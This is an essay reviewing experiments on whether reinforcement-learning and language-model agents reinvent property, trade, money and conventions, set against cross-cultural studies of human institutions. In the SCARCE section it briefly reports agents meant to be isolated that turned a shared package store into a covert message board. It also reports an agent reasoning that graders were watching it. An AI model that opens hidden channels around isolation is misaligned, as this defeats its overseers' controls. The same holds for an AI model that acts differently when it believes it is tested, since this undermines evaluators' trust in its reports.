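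Cars that follow this formula are predictable and usually cooperative, yet the agents coped surprisingly badly with them. In the wider benchmark, agents trained with the simple reward caused the most collisions when the traffic replayed recorded human driving. They had adapted to the habits of their training partners, much as the separately trained Diplomacy agents had.

These results do not rule out a benefit from still more training. Gigaflow's agents took about 10¹² steps, ten times as many, and mastered some skills only late in training. But they also trained among drivers with widely varying rewards. Distelzweig and colleagues credit this variety with narrowing the gap, so Gigaflow's success does not show that scale alone is enough. They add that varying the rewards shifts some of the designers' work from choosing the rewards to choosing how widely they should vary.

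*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence against the need for demonstrations. It trained cars, cyclists and pedestrians together by self-play, without recorded drives or a model of human behaviour. Its agents scored 0.721 on a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. In the same comparison, *SPACeR* (2025), which keeps self-play close to a large model of human driving, scored 0.717, and an earlier method with a human anchor scored 0.690. An imitation model scored highest, at 0.752.

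The designers supplied much of the knowledge that demonstrations would have contained. Pedestrians lose points for walking on the road outside a crosswalk, cyclists gain points for riding near the edge, and cars receive a double penalty for hitting a pedestrian. The limits for comfortable driving came from an analysis of 80,000 recorded scenes. When Chang and colleagues gave all three kinds of road user the same rewards and physics, the score fell to 0.686. Human data therefore still contributed, but as a few numbers and rules instead of examples to copy.

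This test measures resemblance to recorded behaviour, so a high score also does not mean that the agents obey the law. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that richer right-of-way conventions and traffic rules may not emerge if neither the rewards nor the simulated physics captures them.

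## Have artificial agents reinvented property, money and other institutions?

Two people who want the same field have a sharper conflict than two drivers who meet at a junction, because both drivers can get through without a crash but only one person can have the field. The biologist John Maynard Smith and the economist Robert Sugden both used a game called hawk-dove to show how conflicts like the one over the field could end without courts, police or fighting.

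### Property as a convention

Suppose two individuals want a prize worth 4, and the loser of a fight gets −6. Each either fights or yields. If both fight, each wins half the time and gets (4 − 6)/2 = −1 on average. If only one fights, that one takes the whole prize. If both yield, they share it. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other fights | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
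| **Fight** | −1 | 4 |
| **Yield** | 0 | 2 |

If nothing distinguishes the players, the population settles at a mixture in which players fight two thirds of the time. Fighting then earns 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 4 and yielding earns 1/3 × 2, both about 0.67.

Now suppose one of the two already holds the prize, and each player is the owner in half of their encounters. Players who follow the rule "owner fights, intruder yields" never fight each other. Each gets 4 as owner and 0 as intruder, an average of 2. Against rule-followers, a player who always fights gets 4 as owner and −1 as intruder, an average of 1.5, and a player who always yields averages 1. Nobody gains by abandoning the rule, so it is an equilibrium, and its average payoff is three times that of the mixture.

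Respect for possession lasts only if losing a fight does more harm than the prize is worth. If that harm were only 3, someone who always fought would average 2.25 against rule-followers, and that respect would break down.

The reverse rule, under which the intruder fights and the owner yields, gives the same payoffs and is equally stable. But when a follower of one rule meets a follower of the other, both fight half the time and both yield the other half, so each averages only 0.5. So whichever rule has more than half of the population will spread. Swapping the labels "owner" and "intruder" turns one rule into the other, so the relabelling argument applies here too, and learners starting from scratch in this bare game should arrive at each rule equally often.

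Real societies have reasons to favour the rule that owners keep what they possess over the reverse rule, that they give way to intruders. Sugden, drawing on David Hume, argued that possession stands out because it connects a person with a thing in a way that both sides can usually see. The one-off game also leaves out practical reasons. Under the reverse rule, a successful intruder becomes the new owner and must give way to the next arrival, so people have little reason to plant crops. Owners may also fight harder because they know the ground or have put work into it. The reverse rule can still exist where staying put matters little. In the Mexican spider *Oecobius civitas*, a resident will abandon its hiding place to an intruder and look for another, sometimes displacing a neighbour in turn.

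Respect for possession is partly arbitrary in the simplest model but much less arbitrary in a richer one. Learners might rediscover it in settings with investment and repeated intrusion, if they can learn to yield.

### Keeping others out

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve agents on a map with apples. Apples grow back faster when there are more uneaten apples nearby. If agents pick an area clean, no apples grow back there for the rest of the episode. As in Gathering, agents have a beam that removes a rival for 25 steps, and using it earns no reward directly.

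At first the agents wandered at random and the apples lasted. After about 900 episodes, they were so good at collecting apples that they stripped the map well before the end of an episode. At the low point they collected less than half as much as they had when acting at random. Then they learned to shoot one another. Some agents were now always out of the game, which left fewer to harvest. The apples survived and the total harvest recovered to slightly above its starting level, although the agents had not learned any restraint.

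The researchers gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents to see whether it would claim land. That agent guarded a small territory, kept its apples growing and earned more than the others, who stripped the rest of the map of apples. In another experiment, all the agents had the beam, and walls divided the map into regions. Where a region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to exclude others could take most of the rewards for a long time. On one such map, where one region was richer than the rest, the others never caught up.

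These agents did discover one benefit that property also provides, since an agent that can keep others out has a reason to look after what it holds. But they held territory by force, and the designers gave one of them a monopoly on force. Property in the hawk-dove sense requires an intruder to yield even when it could win. A better test would arm both sides and check whether the later arrival gives way without either side firing. Perolat and colleagues point out that their agents also cannot bargain or appeal to local officials, as people who share a resource often do.

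### Barter

Trade usually depends on some kind of property, since there is little point in buying what you can simply take or what someone else will take straight back. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) builds property into its simulator. The simulated world, Fruit Market, contains five Apple Farmers and five Banana Farmers. Apple Farmers harvest apples easily and bananas with difficulty, but get more reward from eating bananas. Banana Farmers are the other way round.

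An agent can announce an offer, such as three apples for two bananas. If a nearby agent has made a compatible offer, the simulator swaps the goods. The agents start with no knowledge of what their actions do, and each learns only from its own experience. They learned to specialise and trade. When the researchers made one fruit scarcer, prices mostly moved as economics textbooks predict. On some maps where prices differed between regions, a few agents became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and carrying it to where it was expensive.

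DeepMind, where the researchers worked, announced that agents could learn such behaviour "without requiring a programmer to encode domain knowledge" (DeepMind 2022). But in the paper, the researchers write that they compromised on this aim to make learning easier, and they report what happened when they removed some of the help.

The offers mattered most. In one version, agents could only drop fruit on the ground, and in another they could only hand it to the nearest agent. Trade was still possible, but the agents almost immediately stopped using either action. An agent that drops an apple does best in the short run by picking it up and eating it, and a partner who receives one can leave without giving anything in return. Offers prevent this cheating because the simulator swaps both goods at once. It enforces every trade as a perfectly reliable court would, so the agents never have to learn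 to trust one another.

Trade also depended on a small penalty for hunger. After 30 steps without food, an agent lost 1 point per step until it ate. When the researchers removed this penalty, agents hardly traded. They ate fruit as soon as they picked it, and Apple Farmers spent much of their time slowly gathering bananas for themselves, so agents rarely had anything to offer. The penalty led agents to carry spare fruit, which let them discover trade by chance.

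Two variations produced something closer to an arbitrary convention. In one, the simulator swapped goods only if two offers matched exactly. Under standard conditions, agents settled early on one apple for one banana and stayed there, apparently because neither side could change the price alone. Trade failed to emerge in four of 14 settings with different supplies of fruit. In the other variation, agents could accept an offer instead of making their own. Although the rules favoured neither role, Banana Farmers ended up making all the offers and Apple Farmers accepting them. Banana Farmers earned almost 1,500 points per episode, while Apple Farmers earned just over 1,000.

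Agents can sometimes learn to trade without an automatic swap. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023), foragers learned to exchange resources by dropping them and picking them up. A campfire made this possible by bringing the agents together for long periods with little else to do. Such learners can therefore discover exchange by dropping, even though it failed in Fruit Market. The designers still helped by giving the agents an occasion to trade, but they did not supply a mechanism for it.

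### A medium of exchange

Barter worked in Fruit Market because each kind of farmer wanted what the other produced. The economists Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright designed a model in 1989 in which this never happens. It has three types of people and three goods:

| Type | Wants | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good 1 | Good 2 |
| 2 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
| 3 | Good 3 | Good 1 |

People meet in random pairs, and each can store only one item. Type 2 wants good 2, which type 1 produces, but type 1 has no use for good 3, which is what type 2 produces. For type 2 to get good 2, somebody has to accept a good they don't want and trade it away later.

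Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1990), in *Money as a Medium of Exchange*, replaced Kiyotaki and Wright's rational traders with simple learners. Each learner had a list of if-then rules, such as "if I hold good 3 and my partner holds good 1, offer to trade". It followed the applicable rule with the highest score, which depended on how well that rule had worked in the past. Storing goods 1, 2 and 3 lowered a learner's utility by 0.1, 1 and 20 per period, and eating the good it wanted raised it by 100.

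The learners soon began to use good 1 as money. Type 2 agents traded good 3 for good 1, which they never ate, and later traded good 1 for good 2. QuantEcon's lecture *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* rebuilds the experiments and finds the same pattern. In its run, type 2 agents held good 1 in 53% of cases, compared with 50% in theory. As the lecture notes, all agents of a type share one list of rules in these simulations, so fifty traders learn as one and coordinate more easily than fifty separate people would.

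The learners had a reason to use good 1 as money, because it had the lowest storage cost. They did worse when the best strategy in theory involved a less obvious kind of money. With the value of eating raised to 500, patient type 1 traders should also accept good 3, despite its high storage cost, because they can soon exchange it for good 1. The learners didn't keep good 3 long enough to trade it. QuantEcon traces this to an overly general rule, "eat whatever you are holding", which made type 1 agents consume good 3 for no benefit. People in laboratory versions of the model often miss this strategy too. Yet Marimon and colleagues mention that agents using a different learning method found it in 25 of 30 runs, so which goods circulated as money depended on how the agents learned as well as on the payoffs.

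They also tried fiat money, which has no use except in exchange, by giving 48 of the agents one token each. The tokens cost nothing to store, nobody could eat them, and their number never changed. The agents quickly learned to accept them for goods. In another version, which kept the storage costs of the first experiment, the economy did not settle into a stable pattern, probably because good 1 cost so little to store that it was nearly as good as a token.

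The agents in this experiment discovered that a token was worth accepting because others would accept it in turn, but they did not invent the token. Their designers supplied it, made it impossible to forge, steal or destroy, and placed the agents in a world where strangers met at random and could not extend credit. If money is just an equilibrium, the agents discovered most of what there is to discover, but the experiment leaves out a good deal if money also needs a recognised status. *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (2025) makes this objection to a family of models, arguing that they treat a medium of exchange as if it were money in general.

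The result may also depend on how far ahead the agents look. In *Emergence and collapse of money in a trade system*, Shinohara varied how much value reinforcement-learning agents placed on future rewards. Short-sighted agents insisted on barter, and more patient ones developed money. Beyond a certain level of patience, money suddenly collapsed and the agents turned to reciprocity. On this evidence, the difficulty of trading does not by itself determine even which type of institution emerges.

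Later simulations often start with money in place. In the AI Economist, a simulated economy, agents trained by deep reinforcement learning buy and sell wood and stone in auctions, pay in coins and owe taxes to a planner. Dizaji (2024) added voting to it in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*. Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *History Matters*, propose virtual money for agents that delegate tasks to one another, so that an agent's balance can summarize its past dealings. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests special currencies for AI agents, partly to keep a crash in their markets from spreading to the human economy. Agents that start with coins can only show how they respond to money, though these may all be sensible designs. Flynn, who studies the origins of money with Q-learning, starts earlier than most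 by asking whether agents can learn to swap goods safely.

### Conventions among language models

Language-model agents can propose rules in words, which makes them much more promising inventors of institutions than agents that can only move and drop fruit. But they have also read about existing human institutions, so they may not be rediscovering them from scratch.

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, published in 2025 by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, describes an experiment in which language model agents repeatedly met in random pairs. At each meeting, both agents picked a name from a list, usually of ten single letters. They gained points if they picked the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own last few encounters, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group. Populations of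 24 agents, and in some tests as many as 200, still converged on a single name.

Some letters won far more often than the one time in ten expected if the models had treated all ten alike. This happened even when a single agent choosing without any history showed no preference. Small differences in how agents reacted to success and failure had grown into a strong bias in the group, so the 1/K argument did not apply to these models. The researchers also added agents that always chose a different letter. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched, and the number needed varied greatly between models and conventions.

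The agents settled on which name to use by interacting, but the instructions told them the rewards, so they did not have to work out that matching was worthwhile.

### Bargaining over a shared computer

*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more room to devise their own rules. Five coding agents each have to rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. They can run and test code only on one shared machine, so they compete for time on it. In the basic set-up, each agent has 25 minutes per task and 1,000 credits, and works through up to four tasks in a row.

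Before each turn on the machine, the agents bargain:

1. Each declares what position in the queue it wants, for how long, and what it will pay.
2. It explains its request.
3. It may exchange private messages with the others.
4. It votes on the final order, and a scheduler allocates the time.

The agents' instructions tell them to treat bids as the main consideration. Kumar and colleagues count a rule or commitment as an emergent institution if the agents devise it themselves and it outlasts the round in which they made it. By this standard they found many. Agents gave up a good position in return for a later favour, agreed to take turns, and kept such promises even when they would have gained by breaking them. One wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Another proposed breaking ties by task number, lowest first, because everyone could apply that rule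 without consulting the others. A different agent later cited the rule as established practice.

The researchers compared eight models. The table gives the share of bargaining rounds in which each behaviour appeared during the first task.

| Model | Reciprocity | Forming coalitions | Protecting a reputation | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 19% | 14% | 30% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 10% | 10% | 32% |
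| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 27% | 6% | 26% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 16% | 1% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4% | 0 | 0 | 15% |

All eight models used the rule that short jobs go first, which is standard in computing textbooks, but only the four newer frontier models regularly formed relationships with particular partners. When the researchers removed GLM-5.3's memory of earlier rounds, its reciprocity, coalitions and concern for reputation all fell to zero.

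Some coalitions shut out agents whose requests were just as good, and agreements often gave way to bidding wars in later tasks. The experiment itself may have caused part of this breakdown of agreements, because after each task agents wrote a report that encouraged them to drop strategies that had not worked. Kumar and colleagues have not tested whether agents would punish someone who broke an agreement, or whether the agents' new institutions improved results for the group.

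The percentages call for some caution. The researchers created their categories by giving a language model the transcripts along with writings on economics and game theory, then revised the list by hand. Language models also did the final classification, and a model exposed to writing about coalitions may label a remark as coalition-building when another reader would call it polite.

Similar behaviour has apparently occurred outside experiments. Kumar and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. They developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files, and pressed one another to keep their commitments.

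### What had these agents already inherited?

None of this amounts to reinventing institutions from scratch, because a language model learns from contracts, court reports, novels about debt and honour, and textbooks on bargaining and game theory. Developers then usually train it further on human judgements of good behaviour. When such an agent returns a favour, it may be responding to incentives or copying what people in its position do in its training texts. Concordia, the framework Dizaji used for simulations with language models, makes the second process explicit. Its agents choose actions by asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person would do.

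SCARCE provides evidence of this inheritance. The agents fell back on familiar scheduling rules, and one reasoned that it was in a negotiation exercise whose graders would check how it handled a constraint. An agent that suspects it is being tested has a reason to display fairness, which graders tend to reward.

Even so, training on text about institutions is not enough to make agents produce them. The older and smaller models had presumably also been trained on a great deal of text about reciprocity, but they almost never reciprocated in SCARCE. A reader commenting on Strange Loop Canon's *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?* pointed to a similar failure in that essay's experiment, where agents' IOUs did not develop into money. This evidence is thin, but it fits the idea that agents need a suitable situation as well as the concept.

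A type of institution is also different from a particular rule. Language models inherit the idea of a tie-break, but the agents in SCARCE could not have learned from any text which tie-break their group would use, because the group had not yet chosen one. In both experiments, the agents applied an idea from the human record to a new case and then settled on a shared answer, much as people do when they start a club or company.

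A clean test of rediscovery would also have to withhold the idea of the institution. Removing the word "money" from the training data would not be enough, because people write about prices, wages, shops and debts so often that a model could still infer the concept. Filtering out enough text to prevent this might leave a model that could barely use language. The designers would also have to leave out ready-made solutions, such as the automatic swap in Fruit Market and the bids in SCARCE, and any instructions that reveal what the researchers hope to see. They could still provide scarce goods, memory, lasting identities and the ability to refuse or retaliate, since people had all of these before they had courts or coins.

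Models trained only on old texts offer a partial solution. Daniel Göttlich, Hans-Joachim Voth and colleagues have built Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on historical texts, and the earliest model's texts stop at 1913. Such a model has still learned about property, money and law from its texts, so it cannot show whether agents would invent them. But researchers could test it on later institutions, such as tradable pollution permits, which economists first proposed in the 1960s. Researchers could give agents built on the 1913 model a shared river and a limit on pollution. If the agents came up with permits that they could sell to one another, they could not have copied the idea from a description of it, though they would still have built it from older ideas, such as property and licences, as the economists did.

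### Institutions for agents that can be copied

Another way around the problem is to look for institutions that are missing from the human record. Gurney and Morstatter (2026) argue in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that artificial agents may need such institutions, because the human record, though enormous, covers only humans, whose institutions were shaped by limits that such agents lack. A plumber's skill, for example, cannot be separated from the plumber, who also promises to do the work, does it, answers for mistakes and collects the money. An AI agent's skill can be copied in moments without copying its bank balance or contracts, and a copy can exist for a single task.

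Gurney and Morstatter illustrate the point with three ways of treating a copy of an agent that plans routes.

| | Agent-task market | Copy-and-clear | Fission and selective succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the copy | A new, independent supplier | Licensed capacity, not a new participant | A successor to the original |
| Owner of the copied skill | The copy | The original owner | The copy |
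| Who owes the work | The supplier that takes the task | A temporary worker with no account | The original and its successors jointly |
| Who gets paid | That supplier | The original owner | Whichever of them does the work |

Under fission and selective succession, a copy inherits the original's standing commitment to provide a service, but not its money. Once the original or any of its copies completes a task, the others no longer have to do it.

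In their simulation, sixteen suppliers and sixteen copies served eight customers, who posted 64 tasks, only four of which could run at a time. Every task was completed under all three institutions, with the same routes and completion times. The outcomes differed only in who existed and who owned or owed what. The market and the succession system each ended with 40 economic participants. Copy-and-clear ended with 24, plus 64 temporary workers that had never held an account.

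A failed task would have revealed these differences, but none failed in the simulation. If a temporary worker botched a delivery, it would have no money to compensate the customer, so someone would have to decide whether the owner of the skill must pay. If a family of copies owed one delivery, each might leave it to the others. Gurney and Morstatter say that the simulation provides no evidence about efficiency or incentives. The researchers, not the agents, wrote the three institutions. Some parts have precedents in companies, which also split and pass on their obligations, although a limited search of the literature found no complete equivalent of the succession system.

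Their argument nonetheless exposes an assumption in the disputed thesis, that an institution's functional core depends only on the problem a group faces. It also depends on what the group's members can do. Gurney and Morstatter cite the economist Narayana Kocherlakota's result that a sufficiently complete memory of past dealings can replace money. Money is useful to people because they forget and cannot inspect one another's pasts. Agents with a shared, reliable record of every transaction might not need money, in which case their failure to reinvent it would not be a failure of learning.

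Gurney and Morstatter accept that a search for workable institutions for artificial agents may keep leading back to the familiar human ones. They would take that result as the first evidence from an actual search that human economic institutions converge for reasons deeper than human limitations.

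## Which institutions have human societies invented more than once?

Gurney and Morstatter's search for institutions that suit artificial agents has a rough counterpart in human history. Some societies developed for thousands of years without contact with one another, so comparing them is a natural experiment. If they arrived at the same institution, the problem they faced may have favoured it. Details that differ may be arbitrary, or they may reflect differences in circumstances that an outsider can easily miss.

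### Seven early civilizations

In *Understanding Early Civilizations*, the archaeologist Bruce Trigger (2003) set out to test two views of culture by comparing ancient Egypt, Mesopotamia, Shang China, the Classic Maya, the Aztecs and their neighbours, the Inka, and the Yoruba of West Africa. Rationalists expect people with the same needs to solve similar problems in similar ways. Relativists hold that inherited beliefs shape what people perceive and want, so cultures differ even in similar circumstances. Rationalists who stress ecology or economics usually expect the most similarity in economic life, where nature limits the options, and the least in art and religion.

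The seven civilizations Trigger compared had very similar politics. All had kings and an upper class that lived off what farmers produced. Their states took two main forms: small city-states among the Maya, the Yoruba, the Mesopotamians and the peoples of the Valley of Mexico, and large territorial states in Egypt, Shang China and the Inka kingdom. Their religions were also more alike than many rationalists would expect, since people in all seven made offerings to sustain the gods they believed the world depended on. Farming varied more than expected, and art styles and personal ideals were the most specific to each civilization. Trigger gave an example in the McGill Reporter's article *Trigger*. An Aztec nobleman and a senior Egyptian official would probably have disgusted each other, because Egyptians looked down on soldiers as crude and violent, but they could have exchanged ideas about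 managing people.

The recurrence of kings fits the idea of a functional core, but offerings are harder to explain this way because a population of learning agents would have no obvious reason to feed gods. Trigger recognised that unconnected societies can resemble each other because all people share certain ways of thinking, or because the environment and the workings of a society limit what is possible. Of these two causes, only the limits would also apply to a learner that does not think like a person.

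Trigger cites the anthropologist George Murdock, who found that few systems of kinship terms are coherent enough to last, although societies can move between them in many ways. Kent Flannery similarly argued that the paths to a complex society vary more than the structures they lead to.

The seven civilizations provide fewer than seven independent trials, however. Egypt and Mesopotamia had early contact, the Maya and the Aztecs belonged to one Mesoamerican tradition, and the Yoruba kingdoms arose much later than the others, in a region with long-distance trade. The strongest comparison is between the Americas and the rest of the world, because states arose in both without any known contact between them.

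### Sharing water, fish and forests

Small communities provide many more cases. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, which many people use and can deplete. Perolat's apple-gathering agents faced the same problem and stripped their map of apples. Many economists had assumed that people would also deplete shared resources unless a government stepped in or someone owned the resource privately.

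Ostrom hoped to find out which specific rules made communities successful. Her team screened more than 500 case studies and coded those with enough information about the rules people followed. The team recorded 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could take, when and where, but the rules associated with success differed from place to place. Ostrom looked for broader regularities instead, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight "design principles" that long-lasting systems tended to share and failed ones tended to lack.

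Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 later studies, which described 77 separate cases in enough detail to code. They split three of the principles in two. The totals in the table vary because many cases lacked information on some principles.

| Principle | Successful cases that met it | Failed cases that met it |
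|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear physical boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Someone monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
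| Penalties increase with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Small groups belong to larger organisations | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

The clearest contrasts concern proportionate benefits and accountable monitors. Two forests in Nepal illustrate the value of accountability. In one, households paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, users did not supervise them, and people were starting to take too much wood. Communities can also ease the second-order free-rider problem by arranging work so that monitoring takes little extra effort. In one Peruvian irrigation system, farmers water one section of land at a time, so neighbours can easily see who is taking water.

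People have repeatedly arrived at sanctioning, but in a more forgiving form than the simplest theory uses. Ostrom found monitoring and local punishment in every self-organised system her team analysed. She found no community that used grim trigger, the strategy of ending cooperation for good after one defection. Under grim trigger, one farmer's theft of water would end all cooperation, and everyone would lose the harvest, including those who had kept the rules. A small fine for a first offence does much less harm and allows for mistakes.

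These correlations do not prove that the principles caused success. In a study of 95 Indian forests, for example, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means moderate support, the 31 studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles averaged 3.97, compared with 3.60 for those that tested them openly, which suggests that the support is not just a result of her admirers finding what they were looking for. A more serious problem is that "rules that suit local conditions" is so loose a description that someone who already knows a fishery has survived can probably find some way in which its rules suit it.

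The communities may not always have invented their rules separately. Cox and colleagues describe irrigators in Peru and New Mexico who normally share water according to the land they farm, but in a drought make sure that every household has enough to live on. Spain ruled both regions for centuries, so the resemblance may come partly from contact, even though the practices appear to have separate origins. The Peruvian practice has Inka antecedents, while Spanish settlers brought their own irrigation customs to New Mexico.

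### Shared morals and ancient laws

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) predicted in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* that people everywhere approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. They searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for evidence, and found relevant moral judgements in 761 of the 3,460 paragraphs they read.

| Behaviour | Societies where the researchers found approval |
|---|---|
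| Respecting others' property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing a disputed resource | 9 |

Of 962 observations, 961 were positive. The exception was from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid. But seven other passages about the Chuuk recorded approval of respecting property.

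This near-unanimity is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted any passage that merely mentioned "property rights" as approval. The low figure for dividing disputed resources is also misleading. Ethnographers often reported praise for sharing, but the researchers counted only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a conflict. They also found more of the seven values in societies that ethnographers had written more about, so some of the gaps probably reflect missing records.

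More specific rules varied considerably. Societies differed over whether women, children or chiefs could own things, and over whether people could own land, movable goods or other people. They also seemed to rank the values differently, with some putting family above the group and others the reverse. A learner that discovered all seven values would still not know how its own society ranked them. The psychologist Paul Bloom objected in a published comment that people also moralise about sex and the treatment of the dead, which a theory of cooperation does not obviously explain.

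Sznycer and Patrick's *Hammurabi in the genome* describes a different kind of test, in which modern people without legal training judged how serious offences from ancient laws were. The offences came from the Laws of Eshnunna, written in Mesopotamia about 3,800 years ago, and China's Tang Code, which is about 1,400 years old. The participants did not see the original punishments, but offences they rated as more serious tended to carry heavier ones. They agreed with the Tang Code, for instance, that beating someone to death in a fight is worse than gambling for goods.

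Participants in Sznycer and Patrick's study considered it a very serious crime for a master to kill an innocent slave, whereas the Tang Code prescribed one year of penal servitude, which the master could avoid by paying a fine. Sznycer and Patrick suggest that people share universal principles of justice but adjust them to local conditions. The study provides some evidence for shared principles, but its participants only ranked offences that ancient lawmakers had already listed, which is easier than working out what the law should forbid. They had also grown up with laws of their own, so they were not learning from scratch.

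### Who owns a harpooned whale?

Property rules show how hard it is to tell an arbitrary detail from a useful one. *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (Ellickson, 1989) examines how whalers settled rival claims on the high seas, mainly between 1750 and 1870. A disputed whale might be worth more than $2,000 when an average American family earned $600 to $800 a year. Yet American whalers resolved their disputes for more than a century with hardly any litigation.

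Their rules differed between fisheries, which Ellickson explained by differences in the hunt.

| Rule | Where whalers used it | Why it suited the hunt |
|---|---|---|
| "Fast-fish": a crew owns a whale while a line connects it to their boat | Greenland | Slow, docile right whales seldom broke the line |
| "Iron holds the whale": the first crew to harpoon a whale can claim it while they keep up the chase | Many American fisheries | Sperm whales often broke free or forced crews to cut the line |
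| The first harpooner and the final captor take half each | Galápagos Islands | The first ship to meet a large school could harpoon many whales and leave the killing to later ships |
| The killer owns the whale but rewards the finder | Cape Cod | Dead finback whales sank, then washed ashore days later |

Ellickson argued that close-knit groups tend to develop rules that minimise the combined losses from disputes and from missed opportunities to produce or trade. The fast-fish rule, which required a line from the harpoon to the boat, made ownership easy to determine. The iron rule led to more arguments because crews could disagree about whether a chase was still on, but it rewarded the dangerous first strike even when the line broke. Whalers never adopted the rule that a whale belongs to whoever holds the carcass, which would have let a ship wait for others to do the work and then pull their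 catch away with a stronger line.

Ellickson's theory is better at ruling out bad rules than at predicting which good rule will emerge. He admits that he devised it after the fact and that it might not have predicted the exact rule in any fishery. If the best rule depended on the type of whale, whalers might have used different rules for right whales and sperm whales in the same waters, but their rules varied by location instead. Their norms also did nothing to prevent overhunting, so rules that benefited whalers in the short run could still harm everyone else.

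The historian Robert Deal (2009) disputes the account that the iron rule began with sperm whaling. In *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish*, he argues that American whalers already followed it by the middle of the eighteenth century in the right whale and bowhead grounds of the North Atlantic, and later took it to the sperm whale fisheries off South America. The rule may still have lasted partly because it suited sperm whaling. In *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms*, Deal (2011) argues that whalers in the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, settled disputes case by case without universal norms. On that view, a court and later legal scholars made whaling customs look more uniform than they were.

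*The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property* (Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues, 2012) tested the theory on 144 students, who hunted circles on a screen in 24 groups of six. In the first experiment, a whole circle was worth a dollar. If two hunters captured the same one, each got 25 cents and the other 50 cents were lost. A plain harpoon cost 10 cents. A coloured one cost 20 cents and marked the circle, so the extra 10 cents was worth paying only if other hunters might respect the mark. The researchers expected groups with slow prey to follow the fast-fish rule and groups with fast prey to follow the iron rule.

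Changing the prey alone did not produce different rules. All six groups with fast prey used the fast-fish rule more than the iron rule, and the six groups with slow prey showed no clear preference. Only three of these twelve groups developed a stable order. All three had slow prey, and in each, someone had proposed a fast-fish rule in the chat between rounds.

The researchers then sorted people by temperament. Students first hunted in pairs, and those who seldom struck a circle that their partner was already pulling in went into "civil" groups. With slow prey, five of the six civil groups followed the fast-fish rule in more than 80% of the throws that did not interfere with another hunter's catch. When the prey became faster, wasteful strikes began to increase on average, but civil groups did not use the iron rule more. Thirteen short rounds may have been too few for a new rule to develop.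 The experiment suggests that a change in the hunt can upset an old rule without producing a better one, and that the hunters' willingness to respect one another matters as much as the prey. Learning agents would lack the students' upbringing and, in most simulations, their ability to discuss a rule.

### Similar results or borrowed rules?

Comparative lawyers have a similar argument about whole legal systems. Functionalists, notably Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz in their textbook on comparative law, hold that different societies face much the same problems and that their laws often reach similar results by different means. They advise lawyers to compare how disputes turn out for the people involved, because legal rules with different names can have similar effects.

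English and German law, for example, both generally require a formality to make a promise of a gift binding. Suppose an uncle promises his niece £10,000 over dinner and then changes his mind. In England she generally cannot enforce the promise because she gave nothing in return (in legal terms, no "consideration"). The uncle could have bound himself by signing a deed, a formal document, in front of a witness. German law has no doctrine of consideration, but its civil code requires a notary to record a promise of a gift, so the niece would lose there too. If the uncle had already handed over the money, he could not reclaim it in either country merely because he had skipped the formality.

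Both systems protect people from promises they make on impulse and let them make serious ones binding. This protection is plausibly part of the functional core, while the choice between a witness and a notary is largely an arbitrary detail. But the two systems can still reach different results. If the niece had paid £1 for the promise, an English court could enforce it because it would not ask whether the price was fair, while a German court could still treat the promise as a gift. A functionalist therefore has to decide which cases matter before calling the systems equivalent.

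The legal historian Alan Watson thought that functionalists underestimated borrowing. In *Legal Transplants* (1974) and later books, he argued that most legal change comes from copying other legal systems and that rules often survive long after the conditions that produced them. Much of modern Europe's private law, for example, goes back to Roman law, which served an ancient slave-owning society. India's Contract Act of 1872, drafted under British rule, generally requires consideration, as English law does, so India and England did not invent that rule independently.

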